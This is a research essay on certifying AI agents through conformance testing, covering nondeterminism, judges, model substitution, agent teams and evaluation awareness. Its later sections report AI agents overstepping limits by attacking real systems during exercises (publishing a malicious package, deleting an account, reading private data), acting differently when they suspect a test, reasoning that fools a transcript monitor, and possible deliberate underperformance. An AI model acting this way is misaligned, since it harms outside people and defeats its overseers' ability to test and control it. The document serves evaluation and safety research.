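An evaluator also learns much less when a model declines than when a system refuses. A system that refuses {*delete*} cannot delete until something else happens, whereas a model that replies "I won't delete that file" has taken one of several possible steps and might delete the file in another run from the same state. Recording that reply as a refusal would wrongly imply that the model could not have deleted the file.

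Tretmans's theory of input-output conformance testing (ioco) suits such systems better. It divides the visible actions into inputs, which the tester controls, and outputs, which the system controls. The system must accept every input in every state, and the tester must accept every output, so the only refusal left is silence, written δ. A state is silent if the system can produce no output and take no internal step until it receives an input. The tester records silence as if it were another output.

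An implementation i conforms to a specification s if, for every sequence σ of inputs, outputs and silences that s allows,

out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ)

Here out(i after σ) is the set of outputs, including silence, that may follow σ in i. In the file agent, the user's *request* to delete a file and the user's *approve* are inputs, and *ask* and *delete* are outputs.

| What has happened so far | What the specification allows next | A fault that a test can find |
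|---|---|---|
| *request* | *ask* | The agent deletes the file at once |
| *request ask* | Silence | The agent deletes without waiting for an answer |
| *request ask approve* | *delete* | The agent does nothing |

The definition covers only sequences in the specification. If the specification does not cover a user's request to "tidy up this folder", every response to it conforms. For an agent that accepts any text, the definition therefore leaves the responses to most inputs unconstrained.

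Tests for ioco also distinguish fewer systems than failure-trace tests do. The coffee machines M1 and M2 differ because a bang switches the drink in M1 but not in M2, and a customer can discover this by refusing tea. In ioco the drinks are outputs, so the customer cannot refuse them. If both machines ignore any input for which their current state has no transition, each may serve tea or coffee after a coin, with or without a bang, and no ioco test distinguishes them.

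Treating *stop* as an input changes the shutdown requirement too. The testable substitute for AG EF *stop* was that *stop* be available whenever the agent comes to rest. If *stop* is a message from the user, the interface accepts it in every state, so even an agent that ignores the message meets the requirement. The requirement should instead restrict the agent's outputs, so that after a stop request the only thing the agent may do next is halt. A single run in which it does something else shows that the agent violates this requirement.

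### When a timeout can stand in for θ

The special action θ occurs only when neither the agent nor the test can do anything more. A timeout establishes this only if an agent that is going to act always does so within the time limit. A model that reasons for ten minutes before its next tool call is still taking internal steps, so a test with a one-minute timeout would wrongly record θ.

The effect of this mistake depends on whether the specification allows silence at that point. After *request ask approve*, a tester with a short timeout fails an agent that is only slow. After *request ask*, the same tester passes an agent that waits five minutes for an answer and then deletes the file without one. *On conformance testing for timed systems* identifies silence and arbitrary delays as difficulties in extending ioco to real time.

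The software that runs an agent can often provide a better signal than a clock. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes magelab, a framework in which each agent has a queue of tasks and messages. A run ends when all the queues are empty or a time limit expires. Empty queues come close to the condition for θ, provided that no background program can add something later. An expired time limit shows only that the evaluator stopped waiting. The paper excludes timed-out runs from its analysis, which is reasonable when comparing scores, but an evaluator looking for violations should keep them because a leak before the time limit still counts as a violation.

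Messages can also cross in transit. An agent might issue a *delete* call just before the user's approval arrives, and the file system might carry it out just after. A log of arrivals then shows the approval first, even though the agent did not wait for it. To check A[¬*delete* W *approved*], the evaluator has to know what the agent had received when it issued the call.

### Actions that the software can refuse

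The software around the model can refuse an action in the theory's sense. In the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, the coding agents have tools for writing and editing files, but the manager has neither. If the manager's model outputs a call to the writing tool, the software has no such tool to run. But the manager can also run shell commands, so to show that it cannot write files, an evaluator has to check what the shell permits.

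It therefore helps to separate the calls the model may output from those the software will carry out. If a permission gate covers every way of deleting a file, the requirement holds whatever the model outputs, and the evaluator can test the gate alone. Without such a gate, the requirement depends on what the model tends to do, and tests can at best support an upper limit on how often the model violates it.

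Blocking an action is more likely to influence an agent's other actions than those of a machine with switches. Suppose that after *read* the evaluator blocks *delete*, and the agent then asks for permission. In the theory, this shows that *ask* was available straight after *read*. With an agent, the blocked call usually produces an error message, which may have prompted the agent to ask. Removing the deletion tool in advance does not solve the problem, because the model's input usually includes a list of its tools, and its behavior may change when one is missing. The closest equivalent to a switch is to discard the call and rerun the agent from a snapshot taken just before it, so that the block never appears in the model's input.

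### Labels that a judge assigns

The file agent has an action called *delete*. A real agent could delete a file through a dedicated tool, a shell command or a line in a program, and it could ask for permission in many ways. A person, a set of rules or another language model has to assign a label to each of these behaviours.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) derives a limit on such judges from the premise that a verdict can depend only on what the judge perceives. A judge must give the same verdict to two actions that look the same to it, so it cannot certify a requirement that depends on a distinction it does not draw.

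A judge might label every change to a file's contents as *write*. If an agent reads a file and replaces its contents with nothing, the labelled trace is *read write*. This trace is consistent with A[¬*delete* W *approved*], but the user has lost the contents without approving anything. Repeating the test does not reveal the loss, because the judge labels the change as *write* every time.

Merging labels can also make a deterministic agent look nondeterministic. Suppose the agent always stops after emptying a file and continues after an ordinary edit. If both actions are labelled *write*, the agent sometimes stops after *write* and sometimes continues, so the W-method and black-box checking no longer apply.

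Mahran proves that adding a judge helps only if it distinguishes something the existing judges do not. Another language model that reads the same tool calls might merge the same actions. A short program that compares the folder before and after each call would distinguish an emptied file from an edited one.

Judges also misapply distinctions that they do draw. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether three small models answered the same prompts differently when a server handled several requests together. A manual review of 63 apparent changes found that only 17 were real. The others were scoring errors, such as counting two refusals in different words as a change. Automated scoring had put the rate of change on safety prompts at 0.51%, and the review implied a corrected rate of about 0.16% for the full set.

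One person did the review and looked only at candidate changes, so the review does not show how many real changes the scorer missed. Those missed changes matter more for certification. The study also concerns text replies, and a judge's error rate on tool calls could be quite different, so the evaluator has to measure it separately.

The choice of judge can also affect the result. Mahran cites research in which changing the judge changed a benchmark score even though the responses stayed the same, and other work in which judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. When Srinivasan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label agents' behaviour, they told it to record a behaviour only if it could quote evidence word for word from the transcript. This safeguard makes false positives easier to find but does not reveal behaviour the judge overlooked.

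### Reasoning and effects outside the log

Hidden reasoning fits the theory well because failure-trace tests allow for internal steps, and a model's reasoning before it acts consists of such steps. An evaluator needs to see the leak to refute AG ¬*leak*, but doesn't need to see the reasoning that led to it.

An evaluator who uses the reasoning as evidence may not see all of it. Some providers conceal it or show only a summary, which may omit the step that mattered. Even a complete record is text that the model produced. Mahran shows that if the evaluator checks the channels against one another, a model that controls one channel, such as its reasoning, can hide only what all the channels outside its influence also miss. For example, if the reasoning reports that the agent has backed up a file, the evaluator can check the file system. But if the reasoning omits a plan that the agent has not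 yet acted on, the evaluator may have no other evidence of the plan.

Unlogged effects are a more serious problem, because they hide the forbidden action itself. For example, an agent might write a script that deletes old files overnight. The log of its tool calls contains only *read*, *write* and *stop*. The deletion happens hours later and is an internal step to the evaluator, so even a thousand clean logs can't rule out an agent that does this in every session.

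The remedy is to record events where they take effect, in the file system or on the network, and to keep recording after the session ends. The agent's inputs need to be recorded in the same way. The agents in magelab share a working folder, so one agent can act on a file another has written, and a log of their messages would not show where the instruction came from.

### Different outputs from the same input

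A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses tokens. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply, but in practice it often does not.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the variation mainly to server load. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the server at the time. Its routines may add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the reply depends on the token chosen.

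Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the model ran with routines that give the same result for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. These routines are slower. In a test on a smaller model, an improved version of them took 42 seconds for a job that the standard software finished in 26.

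In terms of Milner's thought experiment, the other users of a shared server are part of the weather, and the evaluator cannot control them.

Batching can also change whether a model declines. Kadadekar took 55 prompts whose scores had changed with the batch conditions and reran them at temperature 0. With standard serving software, 22 of them changed again, and with batch-invariant routines none did. In a wider study of 15 models, the rate of change ranged from zero to 2.39%. There were 159 changes from complying to declining and 81 the other way, so the changes did not generally favour unsafe answers. But a single change from declining to complying violates a requirement that the agent never complies.

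Small differences between runs have more opportunity to grow over a long task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) analyzes 60,000 runs of coding agents built from three models and two sets of surrounding software. Across ten repetitions of each evaluation, the best and worst shares of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and settings. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Even at temperature 0, one agent's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

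Other agents vary less between runs. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counts the distinct action sequences across five runs on each of 20 questions at temperature 0. The average per question was 2.3 for Llama 3.1 70B, 1.4 for GPT-5, and 1.0 for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An average of 1.0 does not prove that an agent is deterministic, because five runs can easily miss a rare sequence.

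The same study also found that Gemini 3 Pro, at temperature 0.7, at first produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs, because the service did not fully apply the temperature setting until the researchers changed a second setting. An evaluator who missed this would have tested the same branch repeatedly and counted each run as independent evidence.

Evaluators who test at temperature 0 to get repeatable results may be testing an agent that behaves differently from the one people use. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same software. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) shows that hardware and batch size also alter the token probabilities, which can affect replies at any temperature above 0. A leak rate measured on a quiet test server may therefore differ from the rate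 on a busy one. Kadadekar recommends testing with the batch settings that users will get.

If the model, its software and the simulated services all behave deterministically, each test needs only one run, and the stronger results for deterministic systems apply. Users then have to receive the same deterministic version, and the evaluator has to repeat inputs exactly, including any date in the prompt, which would otherwise change from day to day.

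### Memory between sessions

In the theory, every test starts from the same state s0. An agent that keeps notes between sessions does not return to that state unless the evaluator erases the notes. Mahran's results hold only if the same input always gets the same reply, which excludes this problem.

Erasing the memory before each test restores s0, but then the tests cover only the agent's first session with each user. A file agent might ask for permission fifty times, note that the user always agrees, and stop asking. No test that starts with an empty memory and lasts one session would find this.

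The alternative is to treat a whole series of sessions as one run. This gives the evaluator much less evidence, because sessions that share a memory are not independent. If 100 copies of an agent each complete 30 sessions without a leak, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of copies leak within their first 30 sessions.

### Updates, misrouting and substitutes

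The model behind an interface can change while its name stays the same. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the output of Anthropic's Claude models, with different symptoms on different platforms (InfoQ, 2025). One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% at the peak, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

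Agents are especially exposed to faults like this because they call the model many times. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, an agent making 50 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one misrouted call.

Some resellers may also substitute a cheaper model on purpose. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) detect this by asking a model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have characteristic preferences even when they should choose at random. The auditor collects 1,000 answers to each of five such questions from a trusted source, and later 50 answers to each from the suspected service. The auditor then uses a statistical test to compare the two sets of answers for each question, and combines the results. For each of the four claimed models that Miao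 and colleagues examined in detail, more than 99.5% of the verdicts were correct, and an audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

A provider that recognises the audit's questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute. The audit can also raise an alarm when the model is the same but its system prompt or other settings have changed.

*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses providers that substitute only some of the replies. The auditor runs a local copy of the claimed model and measures how unlikely each reply is under that copy. The method first adjusts for any shift that affects all replies alike, such as a different temperature, and then counts the replies that still look out of place. When a substitute wrote 10% of the replies, 200 requests were enough to detect it 99% of the time in the median case. Results varied widely, and in one setting the method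 never detected a substitute that was an earlier release of the same model. For each of the 26 honest services used to check the method, at most 6.9% of audits raised a false alarm. The auditor needs the model's weights, which rules out proprietary models.

For certification, the method of Miao and colleagues is preferable to *API-TAIL* because it is more sensitive to changed settings. Mahran distinguishes the bare model from the deployed system, which includes the prompt, tools and method of choosing tokens. An evaluator certifies the deployed system, so a new system prompt makes it a different agent even if the weights are the same. An alarm from Miao and colleagues' method is therefore a good reason to test again, whereas *API-TAIL* deliberately adjusts for many such changes.

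Neither audit can ensure that a failure rate stays very low. If a substitute answers one request in 1,000, a sample of 200 requests has an 82% chance of containing none of its replies. If that substitute always leaked, it alone would reach a limit of one leak in 1,000 requests, and the audit would usually miss it.

### From one agent to a team

Two agents that each meet a requirement can break it together. Suppose neither ever deletes a file before receiving *approve*, and the evaluator has tested each with a user who sends the approvals. When the two work as a team, the first agent misreads the user's reply and tells the second that the deletion is approved. The second then deletes the file without the user's approval. Each agent still behaves as it did in its own tests, because the first deletes nothing and the second deletes only after receiving an approval.

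Srinivasan and colleagues measured how the safety of work changes when a team of agents replaces a single agent. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to identify at least 95% of the patients with sepsis, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. The agents could not meet both goals with the data they had, so they had to compromise. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model. The researchers ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times.

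Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents identified a share of sepsis patients 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An evaluator therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from its model's results alone, or from a similar team's results on another task.

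Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from agents that kept to their own part of the work. Teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. Across all five models, the estimated gap was 24 points, and it fell to 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. The same explanation worked less well for the recommender. In such a failure, every agent may have followed its instructions, so an evaluator who examined each agent's actions separately might find no violation.

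Asking agents to review each other's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This brought most teams close to a single agent's results. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Their tasks measure how agents trade safety against cost, not whether they break an absolute rule.

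In process theory, a team of agents is itself a transition system, so an evaluator can test it as a single agent and treat the messages between its members as internal steps. The number of states multiplies with each added member, so nine agents with ten states each can have a billion combined states.

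## Agents that can tell they are being tested

An agent can tell an evaluator from a customer only through the actions it shares with them, such as receiving messages, file names and tool results. If those inputs differ between testing and use, the agent's behaviour in use may follow branches that no test entered.

Suppose every file in the evaluator's sandbox has an invented name. Let *mock* stand for receiving such a file and *real* for receiving a customer's file, and compare two agents:

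- S = *mock*·*ask*·*approve*·*delete* + *real*·*ask*·*approve*·*delete*
- T = *mock*·*ask*·*approve*·*delete* + *real*·*delete*

Agent S always waits for approval before deleting, while T waits only in the sandbox. A test that never offers *real* gives the same results on both, because neither agent can take the *real* step unless the test offers it. Extra runs, snapshots or a guarantee of having seen every branch would not distinguish them, but a single run with a customer's file would. A pass therefore certifies A[¬*delete* W *approved*] only for environments that never offer *real*.

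Agent T need not understand what a test is. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes two cases that produce the same test results: fragility, where behaviour happens to depend on some feature of the tests, and strategic dependence, where the agent uses that feature to pursue different aims in different settings.

### How far behaviour can differ

In Santos-Grueiro's definitions, an evaluator using an evaluation regime E can observe a finite set of histories, which are sequences of inputs and actions. A hypothesis θ about the agent specifies the probability π_θ(a | h, z) of each action a after each history h, where z is whatever the agent can detect about its setting. The agent is *evaluation-aware* if its actions depend on a signal Z that carries information about the regime. A hypothesis is *verifiable* under E if every other hypothesis would give the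 evaluator's data a different distribution.

The main theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only finitely many histories, that agents may act on z, and that two hypotheses agree on every observed history but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test within the regime can tell the two hypotheses apart. The probability of a history is the product of the evaluator's probability of sending each input and the agent's probability of each action, averaged over z. The two hypotheses agree on all of these probabilities, so they predict the same data.

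The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption. It never uses the agent's dependence on z, so it applies equally to any input that the evaluator left out. Evaluation awareness matters because it gives a reason to expect different behavior on exactly those inputs. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional and notes that a restricted class of agents, such as those that cannot represent context, could still be verifiable.

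A second result limits how much behaviour can change. Let R be the setting, either test or use with equal probability, and let I(Z; R) be the mutual information between the signal and the setting, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Let V be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. Then

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

with information measured in natural logarithms. Suppose the signal is a single yes-or-no clue that points to the right setting 51% of the time. Then I(Z; R) is about 0.0002 and V is at most 0.02, so an agent that never leaks in tests could still leak in 2% of its decisions in use. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000, the clue could be right at most 50.05% of the time. If the signal gives the setting away completely, the bound is greater than 1 and rules nothing out.

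An evaluator could train a classifier to look for such clues. But even if the classifier does no better than chance, the agent may find a clue the classifier missed.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always mark the bridge in tests, but only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, and the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Across 100,000 episodes in each setting, the first agent failed in 0.009% of tests and 0.024% of episodes in use, while the second failed in 0.008% of tests and 48.4% of episodes in use.

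A demonstration with a language model was less clear-cut. Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to give one harmless label when the system prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. With the original wording, the model was right every time. In 2,880 trials with reworded prompts, it gave the right label 15.9% of the time and no valid label about two-thirds of the time. The model did respond to the announced setting, but reliably only with the original wording, so an evaluator who varied the wording would have noticed odd behavior.

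### A floor and never a ceiling

Mahran's partition theory implies that an evaluator can't certify from behaviour alone that an agent is unable to tell tests from use. The theory sorts inputs into cells, and an agent can tell two inputs apart only if they lie in different cells. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can. In the *echo test*, the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that the evaluator can't tell apart from that input.

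Mahran proves two theorems that point in opposite directions:

- A model at least as sharp as its evaluator can pass every test that the evaluator can grade, as long as each input has an acceptable reply. It can also reproduce the behaviour of any agent whose replies depend only on distinctions that the evaluator draws.
- A model that cannot separate two inputs with no acceptable reply in common fails on at least one of them once the evaluator has tried both.

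Passing the echo test on every input therefore certifies that the model is at least as sharp as the evaluator. The test puts no upper limit on what the model can distinguish, because a much sharper model could pass in the same way.

Mahran's example has twenty inputs, each a worked solution with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. The judge reads only the answer. One model also reads the reasoning and a second does not, but both reply to every input with a valid solution that has the same answer as the input. Both pass on all twenty inputs, so the judge cannot tell which one reads the reasoning. A third model mistakes 8 for 3, so it gives the same reply to a valid solution ending in 8 as to one ending in 3 and fails on one of them.

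A second judge who reads the reasoning raises the minimum ability that the test can establish. The judges can now confirm that the first model notices flaws if it includes them in its replies. If it keeps replying with valid solutions, it fails exactly where the second model does, and the judges cannot tell whether it is unable to notice flaws or unwilling to show that it can.

Likewise, a model that correctly sorts transcripts into tests and real sessions has shown that it can tell them apart, but one that sorts them at random may still be able to.

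Mahran's theorems exclude agents with memory, and they have other limits. An imitation escapes every evaluator only if it is exact. An evaluator who can perceive a difference from the original can tell that the model is not the one it resembles, but this does not prove that it is hiding anything. The theorems show that suitable replies exist, but not that a model could work them out or would tend to give them. Chance also weakens the second theorem, because a model that answers at random may pass the echo test on two inputs it cannot tell apart, with probability at most 1/4, or 4^(−m) if the evaluator tries each input m times.

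### Four tests that reached the real internet

In 2026, Claude models attacked real systems during exercises and mostly described those systems as part of the exercise. Evaluators usually worry about the opposite problem, that an agent will recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents in September. Each happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a piece of secret data. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

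- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious package on PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, all of them probably scanners run by security firms. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's database.
- *An internal research model* lost its target when the environment shut it down after 24 hours. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it was a sealed replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped when it recognised a real company.
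- *Claude Opus 4.7*, in four separate runs, attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a second misconfiguration prevented this. It then broke into an outside party's system and read one person's private information.

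In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. In September, it concluded that it had relied too much on the models' statements. It now attributes their behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

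The main evidence of bias comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own, and the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the systems as real for only 1% of its actions. In Mahran's terms, Mythos 5 could draw the distinction but did not use it.

### Whether the cue changed behaviour

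Anthropic also reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, much as an evaluator would with snapshots, and edited what the models had just seen.

| Model and moment | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the upload | Signs of a real system | 88% of reruns said the target might be real, up from about 11%, but about 45% still acted outside the sandbox, as before |
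| Mythos 5, same moment | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | No rerun continued by the original route, but 22% looked for a simulated way to upload |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | A record of the company's long history | About 67% acted against the company, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7, same moment | A banner forbidding access | About 23% acted, nearly all of them only reading data |
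| Opus 4.7, same moment | An operator's note forbidding access | None acted |
| Internal model, on recognising a real company | None | 5.5% stopped within ten actions |
| Internal model, same moment | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | All stopped |

Signs that the system was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote about its situation but barely changed what it did. To measure how much a test affects a model's actions, an evaluator therefore has to vary these signs and compare the actions, as Anthropic did, rather than count how often the model mentions being in a test.

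The internal model's reruns also show that a single run can be misleading. In the original run, the model recognised a real company and stopped, which looks like a working safeguard, but in reruns from the same point it usually carried on.

Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of its answers to direct questions, and in 27% when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that operators would not read.

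Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise and ran newer models in it. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software, in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm only when they said the environment was simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and were less likely to cause harm after reaching it.

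These models were right that the environment was simulated. If they could always recognise a real system, they might behave much more safely in use than in these tests, but Mythos 5's mistake on the real internet is a reason not to assume they can. Anthropic also warns that the measured rates of misbehaviour are probably too high, because its automated auditor tried to provoke it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used simulated copies of its own evaluation to investigate a separate incident involving Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions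 a simulation.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation. It continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with more exercises that teach a model to respect limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the resulting model scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But Anthropic also measured this in simulated scenarios, so the comparison can't rule out that the extra training made the model better at recognising tests.

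### When the test environment is open

In the theory, a test and an agent interact only with each other, and every visible action requires both of them. In the four incidents, the models also interacted with a package index and several companies' servers. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but they could still connect. An evaluator can check for internet access by trying to connect from inside the sandbox before the agent starts.

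Testers also can't assume that every run in an open environment starts afresh. Opus 4.7's four runs attacked the same real company, where the model found accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. Resetting the sandbox could not remove those accounts, so the later runs may have started from a different state.

Evaluators may not know which of their tests had internet access. Anthropic found the first three incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 runs that might have had it. That review missed another set of runs with access, which included the fourth incident, from January. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

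AISI had deliberately left its environment open to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access was then standard in AISI's cyber tests, and that in 9 of 43 runs Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. AISI (2026) has since said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The sandbox boundary is therefore a component to test separately, like the permission gate.

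An agent that believes everything is a simulation could also cause harm outside tests. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards this belief whenever they are uncertain, because so much of their training takes place in simulated environments. A test suite should therefore include realistic settings in which someone wrongly tells the agent that nothing is real.

### Tests closer to real use

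One way to counter evaluation awareness is to remove the cues that reveal a test. OpenAI's method of replaying users' conversations does this for the model's first reply, since real people wrote everything the model sees. Once the agent calls a tool, a simulator has to invent the result, and the invented result may reveal the test. Anthropic's simulated exercise had a similar problem because a language model wrote the messages from people, and they could read as machine-written.

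Santos-Grueiro's bound implies that weakening the cues that reveal a test reduces how much an agent's behaviour can differ between testing and deployment, even if some cues remain. But realistic inputs help only if the tests also cover the right situations. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Its pre-release tests now include one, and the company is adapting them to cover runs of thousands of turns and tasks that are impossible as specified.

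### Measuring during deployment

Monitoring real sessions avoids the gap between testing and use. If it covers every session, knowing about it doesn't help an agent tell one session from another. However, monitoring provides no evidence before release, and it prevents harm only if it can block an action in time.

Anthropic ran several monitors over the incident transcripts, and its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that run closely resembled an ordinary exercise.

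A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitor treated it as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

This kind of oversight may become harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

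### Looking inside the model

Two agents can act identically in every test and still compute their actions differently. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes recording internal activity along with inputs and actions, which can separate hypotheses that behaviour alone cannot. By Mahran's argument, this evidence also gives only a lower bound on the distinctions a model represents. A probe that responds differently to two inputs shows that the model represents them differently, but a probe may also miss a difference and respond to both in the same way.

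Anthropic applied two such tools to Mythos 5's transcript. One translates the model's internal activity into short texts. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the translation indicated that it was real. The other tool measures how closely the activity resembles what usually precedes a given word. It detected words of doubt such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. Both results suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic does not consider either result conclusive, because the first tool can invent content and the second only scores individual words.

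## Writing the certificate

A certificate is a written claim that an agent meets a requirement, together with the assumptions and evidence behind it. AI developers already publish longer documents of this kind, called safety cases, to argue that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. An outside review in April 2026 found that the main claim of one safety case went well beyond what its tests could support.

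### The dispute over DeepMind's safety case

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the case in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
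- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Phuong and colleagues supported the first premise by comparing the model to an employee, since ordinary oversight has kept all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies. They supported the second with the model's generally poor results in five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reject both premises as unproven. Against the first, they cite two accidents in which ordinary oversight let one bad change through without anyone having to hide it. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes.

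The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest. DeepMind's case does not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which is $1 billion for financial losses. Knight Capital lost about $460 million, which is below that threshold. CrowdStrike's update exceeded it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone, and one example refutes the claim that ordinary oversight always prevents severe harm.

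Against the second premise, the reviewers point out that nine of the eleven awareness tests check the same thing: whether the model notices that it has to edit a configuration file to finish its task. They also found that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. They rate the evidence that the model lacks top human stealth as moderate for these particular tasks and weak for deployment.

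Their most general objection is that black-box tests alone cannot provide enough assurance for such a decision. Systems that can cause severe harm typically must be shown to have failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and the reviewers know of no way to show this by black-box testing alone. The arithmetic supports them, since establishing a limit of one in a billion takes three billion clean runs.

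DeepMind's argument was meant to avoid this arithmetic. A model that lacks an ability fails every time, so a few good tests might be enough to show the lack. But a model may also fail because it is underperforming on purpose, or because the test gave it too few tools. In CTL terms, "the model can cause severe harm" has the form EF *harm*, which a single success confirms but failures can't refute, however many there are. DeepMind needed to establish the negation, AG ¬*harm*, which takes a further argument that failing the tests shows inability. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that a model might underperform deliberately, but the reviewers found no argument in the case to rule this out.

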